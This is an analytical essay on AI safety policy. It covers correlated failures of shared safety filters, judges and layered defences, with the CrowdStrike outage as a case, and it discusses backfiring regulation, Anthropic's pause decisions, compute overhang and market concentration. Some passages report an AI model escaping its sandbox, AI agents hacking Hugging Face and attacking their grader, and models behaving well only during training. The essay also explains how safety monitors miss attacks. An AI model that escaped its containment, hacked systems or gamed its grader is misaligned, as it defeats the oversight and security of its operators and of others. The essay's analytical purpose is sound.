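|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms that fail | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | about 1 in 100 million billion | 1% |

The switch halves the expected number of failures, but any attack that gets past the shared filter will do so wherever the filter is used. Failures that tend to happen together are called *correlated*.

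Whether the firms should switch depends on how much worse it is to fail together. If an isolated failure does 1 unit of harm, the separate filters have an expected harm of about 0.2 units. The shared filter has the same expected harm if ten simultaneous failures do 20 units, which is twice the harm of ten separate failures. The firms should therefore switch unless failing together is more than twice as bad as failing separately. If the shared filter missed only 0.2% of attacks, failing together would have to be more than ten times as bad for the separate filters to be the better choice.

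If ten hospitals lose their computers, it matters a great deal whether this happens on the same day, because ambulances cannot take patients to the next hospital if that one has also closed. The timing hardly matters when ten shops each lose some customer records.

Attackers can also keep trying. An attacker who targets the firms in turn needs 50 attempts on average to get past each separate filter, or 500 for all ten. Against the shared filter, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to find an attack that works and can then reuse it on the other nine firms. Although the shared filter is better, defeating it at all ten firms therefore takes about a fifth as many attempts, unless someone notices the first breach and repairs the filter in time.

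### How one update stopped 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which organisations install to detect and block intruders. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. This lets it stop malicious programs as they start, but a crash in the kernel brings down the whole computer. CrowdStrike sends Falcon new detection rules several times a day so that it can recognise new methods of attack.

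CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. The code that fed data to these rules sent only 20 values. At first this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests used the same wildcard and did not reveal the problem.

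On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a rule that checked the 21st field. The program that validated such files also assumed there would be 21 values, so it approved the file. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). During those 78 minutes, any Windows computer online and running a recent version of Falcon could download the file. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was so wide because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. The journalist Eric Geller put the damage at billions of dollars. A safeguard's market share can therefore be a poor guide to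 the systemic risk it creates.

CrowdStrike then added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of its data, and tests that cover every field. It began releasing new rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and gave customers more control over when and where to install them. Microsoft announced that all makers of security products in its partner programme would have to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised some of these companies an early version of Windows features that let security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications.

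If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines, it could have seen the crashes after losing about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would have waited longer for the file, which was meant to detect a technique that attackers were already using.

### What linked the outages of November 2026?

The NSA outage of 17 November 2026 was one of several that month. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the explanations that each organisation gave.

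| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services worldwide | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions | A software bug |
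| 17 November | Apple | App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | A classified internal network | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

United Airlines and Marriott also had problems during those days. The government and the companies all said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft also said that AI did not cause its outage. An anonymous source told the Associated Press that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has linked that breach to the outages.

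AI was indirectly linked to some of the disruption that month. It had helped to find the PHP flaws, and Clayton blamed the patching of those flaws for the NSA's outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that this patching caused some limited outages and delays. The start-up Calif also used AI to find a bug in the programming language Java, and on 17 November US authorities urged organisations to install the update that fixed it.

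Hurried patching explains the other outages less well. Microsoft began installing its defective network fix in the summer, before the PHP alert in October. The other explanations mention no urgent security patch. Microsoft's outage is better evidence of the danger of relying on one supplier, because a single defect interrupted email around the world.

Hurried patching could make failures correlated even when firms use different software. If an alert gives every firm the same deadline, they may all cut their testing short in the same week. Researchers could check this by comparing how many outages occur after urgent alerts and in ordinary weeks.

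### When everyone uses the same algorithm

A farmer who plants a single crop, a practice called monoculture, can lose the whole harvest to one disease. By analogy, researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can do harm even without a sudden failure. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

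For example, suppose only one of three candidates is any good. Each firm's own recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm does better, with 54%, 27% and 19%.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her unless the algorithm ranks her last, so she gets a job 81% of the time. If both rely on their own recruiters, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently compares the two remaining candidates and picks her 65% of the time. Overall, she gets a job 82.5% of the time with the recruiters, although each is less accurate than the algorithm.

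Each firm will nevertheless choose the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires the good candidate 40.5% of the time if it also uses it, and just under 40% of the time with its own recruiter. The algorithm is also better if the rival uses a recruiter. With both using it, the firms together make slightly worse decisions.

The loss in this example is small, and later work suggests that this is typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and found no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that the critics have exaggerated the problem. In its simulations, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of every firm's separate estimates. Separate estimates came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last.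 A shared system can beat a diverse one if it combines the same information, although Hedden and Raghavan doubt that building one would always be practical for firms.

A firm that rejects one candidate hires another, so the number of jobs limits how many people a shared hiring algorithm can exclude. No similar limit applies to the number of attacks that get past a safety filter. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if every firm hired anyone above a set score. They consider such a hiring rule unrealistic, but it describes a safety filter well, because a filter judges each request separately.

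*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a similar rule for job interviews. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to score applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the scores had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but in the simulation about 20% received none. Some firms would have picked the same model by chance, but too rarely to explain most of the gap.

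### Different models, same mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Firms that each choose the best model available may therefore be exposed to many of the same errors, even if they use different suppliers.

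Testing models in pairs can also understate the risk that they will all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, whereas the errors of each pair implied only 2.3%. That 5.2% is just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

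Developers often use language models to grade the work of other models, and some use a panel of them in the hope that the errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine such judges on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member.

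*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even less favourable result for voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Instead of counting votes, a firm could block a request whenever any model objects. But on 71% of the questions, at least one of Kohli's nine judges was wrong, so such a rule might block a great many harmless requests.

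None of these studies tested safety filters under attack, so they don't show how often real filters miss the same attacks. But they do show that buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors, which weakens the case for keeping filters separate. Suppose each of the ten firms' separate filters still misses 2% of attacks, but 0.5% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all ten. Switching to the shared filter then raises the chance that all ten fail from 0.5% to 1%, instead of from almost nothing to 1%. For the switch to do more harm than good, failing together would have to be more than three times as bad as ten separate failures, instead of more than twice as bad.

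### Filters, evaluators and standards

AI developers often use several layers of protection in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the layers add no protection.

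Dung and Mai then compared seven methods of making AI behave as intended against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three methods that are cheapest to add to current models, including training from human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. For instance, all three may fail if a model learns to behave well only during training. Methods with different weaknesses tended to cost more or make the system less capable, which gives competing developers a reason to avoid them. Dung and Mai based the comparison on judgement rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory.

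A filter can also have the same weaknesses as the system it monitors. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that a robot's guardrail may be less independent than it looks if both the guardrail and the robot use large AI models. Even models from different companies may have learned from the same data.

Evaluators have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. If many developers relied on one such judge, the same blind spot could affect all their release decisions. CrowdStrike's validator failed in much the same way, because it checked the new file against a definition that already contained the error.

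A common safety standard can spread a blind spot even if every firm builds its own filter. If the standard's test omits a type of attack, firms can pass without stopping that attack. The danger is greater if firms also drop their own checks. *The AI Safety Paradox*, an opinion piece from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues without data that developers skip important security controls when they see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code. If it is right, the training behind a few popular models could be the only safeguard in thousands of products.

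### Why another layer can make things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults in complex systems can combine in ways nobody foresees. A safety device adds parts that can contribute to these combinations. At the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit, engineers had added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

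The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), later argued that backup systems can hide faults and make a system harder for its operators to understand. Backups can also lead people to assume that someone else is checking, as busy code reviewers may do, or encourage managers to run the system harder.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to AI. It warns that organisations often multiply the small failure rates of separate components and then ignore the tiny result, such as one in ten billion. It adds that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified.

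CrowdStrike's tests show how several layers of checks can give false confidence. The new type of rule passed automated tests and a stress test, and the first rules of that type worked on customers' computers. Each success seemed to be more evidence that the design was sound, but none of these tests or early rules had used the 21st field.

Some extra layers are worth adding despite Perrow's argument. One of CrowdStrike's remedies was a check that stops Falcon from reading a value that does not exist. This extra layer is simple, does not depend on the other tests being right, and would have prevented the crash. An extra layer is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes, which is easier to judge when few other parts depend on that layer.

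### Are shared safeguards easier to repair?

Defenders of shared safeguards point out that ten firms can test one shared filter more thoroughly than ten separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan add that faults may be easier to detect when a single algorithm determines the results. A repair can also reach everyone at once. CrowdStrike corrected its faulty file in 78 minutes, and the correction protected every computer that had not yet downloaded the faulty version. If each customer had written its own software with a similar bug, each would have had to find and fix the bug itself.

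Restoring the affected computers took longer than correcting the file, because the new file could not by itself fix a computer that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines manually and sent hundreds of engineers and experts to help. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were online again.

CrowdStrike could respond quickly because computers crashed and customers noticed at once, but an AI filter that misses a new kind of attack keeps running normally. Releasing the filter in stages would reveal crashes and false alarms but could easily leave missed attacks undiscovered. To find them, firms need a second check that doesn't miss the same attacks, even if it is less accurate overall. Suppose one of the ten firms also ran a different filter that missed 20% of attacks. If its errors were independent of the shared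 filter's, it would catch 80% of the attacks that got past the shared filter. That firm could then warn the other nine.

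## Do safety rules push AI development towards less careful developers?

Safety rules can push AI development towards less careful developers, but there is little evidence that they have done so on a large scale. In theory, a weak rule for one company can lead another to do less safety work, leaving the product less safe than with no rule. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause because it feared losing ground to careless rivals, but it admitted that this had not happened yet. American firms are adopting Chinese models, apparently because the models are cheap and easy to adapt.

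### A rule that makes products less safe

Many AI products are the work of two companies. A general developer builds a model with many possible uses, and a specialist adapts it for one of them, such as screening patients. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

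In the simplest version, the general developer moves first and adds an amount of safety *g*. The specialist then adds *s*, so the finished product has a safety level of *g* + *s*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue, but each pays for its own safety work. If each unit of safety brings in 4, the companies split the revenue equally, and cost equals investment squared, they earn

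- general developer: 2 × (*g* + *s*) − *g*²
- specialist: 2 × (*g* + *s*) − *s*²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Both companies stop at 1, so the product's safety level is 2 and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6. Products already reach 2, but the rule lets the general developer stop investing in safety and rely on the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. The specialist would receive 3.2 and spend 1.6² = 2.56, so it would keep 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market. The general developer would receive 3.2 and spend nothing, which is more than the 3 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

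The general developer gains from doing this whenever half the revenue, which equals twice the required level, is more than 3. A floor below 1.5 therefore changes nothing, one between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety, and one above 2 raises it. The offset can't be expressed as a percentage because the expected benefit was zero.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some safety floor just below the unregulated level will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The range of harmful floors is wider when the general developer keeps more of the revenue. They also used a computer to solve 49,686 games in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety, and again found that weak floors could backfire when they fell mainly on the specialist.

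The table applies their formulas to several rules in the same example.

| Minimum safety required | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 from the specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.4 from the specialist | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 from the general developer | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
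| 1.2 from the general developer and 2.4 from the specialist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A strict safety floor that applies only to the specialist raises safety but leaves the specialist worse off. With the floor at 2.4, the specialist would lose money if it did all the work, so the general developer does just enough of it to keep the specialist in the market.

### Why rules for both companies can help

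With safety floors of 1.2 and 2.4, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Without the floors, each company does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of that work but receives only half of the extra revenue.

The companies could promise to add 1.2 each. But once the general developer had done its part, the specialist would earn 3.4 by adding only 1, compared with 3.36 if it kept its word. The general developer can foresee this, so it has no reason to make the extra effort. A legal minimum makes the promise enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could explain why some companies ask for regulation. In this example, the companies would earn most with floors of 2 and 4, which would double the safety of the product and give each of them 4.

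In the model, a specialist can make up for any safety work the general developer leaves undone. In practice, a firm that sells medical software can test an AI system on medical cases and add its own filters, but it may be unable to remove a hidden flaw from a system it did not train. If so, a general developer that stopped investing in safety would do more damage than the example suggests.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It has only one general developer, whereas a real specialist that had to pay for all the safety work could look for a supplier willing to share it. It also leaves out that general developers sell directly to the public and have reputations to protect. The model is too optimistic in other ways. Its customers pay for every unit of safety, although real customers often cannot tell how safe a product is, and its payoffs leave out harm to bystanders.

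The example therefore shows how a rule could backfire if it applies only to specialists and requires less safety than they already provide. It does not show that any existing law has backfired. Researchers could test for this by comparing how much general developers spend on safety before and after a country regulates only the companies that adapt their models.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

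In Laufer and colleagues' model, safety work moves from one company to another, but the same companies keep building the product. Developers more often worry that the most advanced work will move to rivals that take fewer precautions.

Anthropic gave this risk as its main reason for changing its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Since 2023 the company had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety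 restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic was describing a danger it expected, and wrote in the same policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company also had other reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Its example was a security standard for resisting the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

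The old promise may also have discouraged honest assessments. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that reaching a higher threshold could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. A strict rule can therefore make a developer look safer than it is.

Williams and Freund also point out that the promise was always weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy starts with less protection and adds more if rivals do the same or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. In the second case, Anthropic says it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Williams and Freund came to prefer this to a promise that the company would not keep, though they worry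 that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Whether a pause makes the world less safe depends on how much ground the careful company loses. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post, offers some illustrative odds. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when your company builds it quickly, and 60% when a rival does, he argues that stopping alone is a bad bet. To extend his example, assume that whoever gets there first determines the outcome and that your company has an even chance of being first:

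- carrying on gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%
- stopping for good gives 60%
- a delay that raises your own odds to 90% but cuts your chance of being first to 40% gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%

The delay does net harm only if it cuts the developer's chance of being first to less than a third. Displacement is therefore a much better argument against stopping for good than against a delay. The argument also relies on each company's judgement of how safe it is compared with its rivals. If every developer thinks it is 20 points safer than the others, they will all decide to carry on.

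### What did Anthropic's six-week delay cost?

Nine months after the policy change, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Pretraining* is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy it. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects from teams that make models more capable.

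Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the delay shortened the lead over China by the full six weeks, it would cut a 12-month lead by 12% and a 6-month lead by 23%.

The effect on dangerous capabilities may be far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it would postpone these capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the effect is limited because research continues while pretraining is delayed. If Anthropic falls behind by no more than two to three days, it loses less than 2% of the lead over China.

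A delay this short gives careless rivals little opportunity, but it gives the public little extra time, so its value depends mostly on what the reassigned staff achieve. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company's voluntary steps to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Independent evaluators with access to internal schedules could answer that. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, partly so that others could check claims about slowing down.

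The delay is still some evidence that a single company can hold back despite competition. OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August, though only after a model escaped its sandbox. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's announcement. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, less than two weeks after their stock market debut. Neither company stopped for long, so we can learn little from these cases about how much a pause of a year or more would hurt a company.

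### Does a pause store up computing power?

Opponents of long pauses argue that progress would resume with a dangerous jump. A ban on larger training runs does not stop factories from making AI chips. Unused computing time is lost, but the number of chips keeps growing, and when the ban ends, a developer can use all of them to train one model.

Suppose that available computing power doubles every year and that developers use all of it to train one new model a year. Without a pause, the next three models would use 2, 4 and 8 times as much as today's. After a three-year ban on larger models, the first new one could use 8 times as much. Developers would have skipped the two models in between and missed the chance to find and fix their faults.

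However, even in this example, the pause never makes AI more capable than it would otherwise have been. Computing power reaches 8 times today's level in the third year either way, and the pause keeps models weaker until then. The possible harm comes from the sudden change, and a defender of the pause can argue that three years of safety research should be weighed against it.

The jump may also be less than eightfold. Companies that cannot train larger models have less reason to buy chips, although they still need some to serve their customers. If computing power grew by 40% a year during the pause instead of doubling, the jump would be about 2.7-fold. A regulator could also lift the ban in steps, for instance by limiting each new model to twice the computing power of the previous one. Developers would then build the intermediate models that the jump would have skipped, but the delay would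 be longer, and the limit would work only on developers within the regulator's reach.

How much developers lose by skipping a model depends on what they can learn from the models they already have. Amodei wrote in September that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

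Research methods can accumulate during a pause in training, just as chips can. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. A ban on training that left researchers free to work would let those improvements build up for the next model. Lifland estimates that a company that loses six weeks of pretraining loses only three days of progress, which suggests that this happens on a small scale even during a short delay. The AI Futures Project favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would also slow the development of new methods.

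None of this matters much for Anthropic's six-week delay. If the company's computing power doubles every year, it grows by about 8% in six weeks, far too little to cause a dangerous jump. The argument is stronger against a pause of several years.

### How long could the United States slow down alone?

A long pause in one country could also give developers elsewhere time to catch up. In November, Amodei opposed a general pause partly for this reason, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to slow down without stopping, and to keep the restrictions on chip exports. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

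Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

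Lifland and Amodei therefore both accept that displacement limits how long one country can slow down alone, but they disagree about how long safety work will take. If it takes a year or two, the present lead might cover much of that time, and chip controls could help with the rest. No plausible lead would cover a decade, so if the work takes that long, a rule in one country can only be a first step towards a rule in several countries.

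### Are safety rules driving American firms to Chinese models?

American firms are already adopting Chinese open-weight models, which can look like displacement. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), an article in The Record, describes a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on 20 November. Its examples of such firms include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

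But according to the report, firms use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at their work. Some customers would want to train a model further on private data and run it in-house even if no government regulated AI. The report is therefore weak evidence that safety rules drove firms away from American models.

Safety could still play a part if American developers pass on the cost of testing, monitoring and compliance in their prices. To measure this, researchers would need to know how much of the price difference comes from precautions rather than profit margins or the cost of running a larger model. When a competitor gives its model away, there would be a price difference even if American developers spent nothing on safety.

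A better test would follow customers before and after a rule takes effect. If safety rules push customers towards less careful developers, firms should switch more often when a new rule blocks something they were doing, while unaffected firms should switch no more often than before. Voluntary precautions could provide similar evidence. Amodei said that Anthropic had paused some model launches, so researchers could check whether customers waiting for a new Claude model turned to a Chinese one during a pause.

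The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing better American open models. Those measures might reduce the security risk whether firms switched to Chinese models because of safety rules or price. But if they switched because of price, relaxing American safety rules would do little to win them back.

### Limits that favour one way of building AI

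Displacement can also happen inside a single company, when a rule limits one way of making a model more capable and leaves another open. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

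To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigns to each actual next word. They then divide 1 by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4, the same as for a guess among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

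The measure suits pretraining because calculating it takes little compute, developers can follow it throughout a training run, and models usually become more capable as it falls. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as fixing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A developer whose model had reached the perplexity limit could keep making it better at hacking or AI research through rewards, and its perplexity score might not change.

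Such a shift could create a countervailing risk if reinforcement learning is more dangerous than the pretraining it replaces. A model that learns from rewards may learn to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Amodei wrote that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they also tried to break into the "grader" that judged their work. A text-prediction score would be unlikely to reveal this kind of failure, though the incident does not show that more reinforcement learning would make it more common.

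Kaplan is predicting the effects of a rule that no company has adopted, and he works for a competitor of the company that proposed it. The mechanism he describes is still convincing, because developers already use reinforcement learning and could avoid the limit without inventing a new method. His objection is a reason not to use perplexity alone. The safety documentation that OpenAI wants developers to produce for training runs with reinforcement learning could cover much of what a perplexity limit would miss.

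Limits based on computing power have a similar weakness. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that began at that level would not have covered them. Their developer probably used less computing power because its algorithms had improved, not to avoid a rule, but a threshold would give developers another reason to improve their algorithms instead of using more chips.

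### Did safety-minded companies speed up the race?

A company founded to make AI safer can be seen as a precaution, and critics of Anthropic argue that this precaution has backfired. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all share one objection.

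Amodei's November essay does not mention the statement, but it defends Anthropic's strategy in general terms. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy. It also attracts recruits who care about responsible practices, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a responsible practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead to keep to its mission.

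There is some evidence that rivals imitate Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months after Anthropic published its first in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. They add that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But they fear that rivals will also imitate Anthropic in weakening their commitments.

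Amodei concedes the critics' main point, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even the best current practices are far from adequate. If those practices were good enough, a faster race in which everyone adopted them could still reduce the overall risk.

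The evidence of acceleration is also incomplete. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI itself. This doesn't show that Anthropic's rivals would be moving more slowly if it didn't exist. OpenAI and Google had strong commercial reasons to develop AI in any case.

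Amodei also says that a company can drive the Race to the Top from behind to some extent, though less powerfully. This weakens Anthropic's February argument that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. If a company in second place can still influence the others, a modest delay harms it less than the policy implies.

Anthropic's delay until January is a small test of both arguments. If leading by example works, we would expect some rivals to announce similar delays or explain why they don't need them. If the February argument is right, we would expect rivals to use the six weeks to get ahead.

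## Do AI safety rules concentrate control in a few companies?

Safety rules can concentrate control over AI, but no one has yet measured this effect well. Complying with a rule can cost a small company a far larger share of its income than it costs a large company. Lawmakers may also let the leading developers make agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid. And a developer or a government may decide that the strongest systems are too dangerous for general use, which leaves control of those systems with the few people who already have it.

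### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose every developer of advanced AI, whatever its size, had to pay for an independent safety audit costing $20 million a year, a figure invented for illustration. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. If both had a profit of 15% of revenue before the audit, the large company would keep almost all of its profit and the small one would make a loss. The small company might then close, sell itself to a rival or stop building its own models.

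Safety rules that mainly require monitoring for misuse handicap small developers less than rules that mainly require testing. This is because testing a model costs about the same however many people use it, while monitoring costs more as the number of users grows.

A government could also spread the cost by paying for both audits with a levy of about 0.2% of revenue. The large company would then pay $39.8 million and the small one $0.2 million. Both companies would still be audited, but the large one would pay for most of its rival's audit.

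### How size thresholds change the burden

US lawmakers have mostly dealt with this problem by exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, "focuses oversight on the largest developers", according to Representative Obernolte's office. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of developers in the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

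| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
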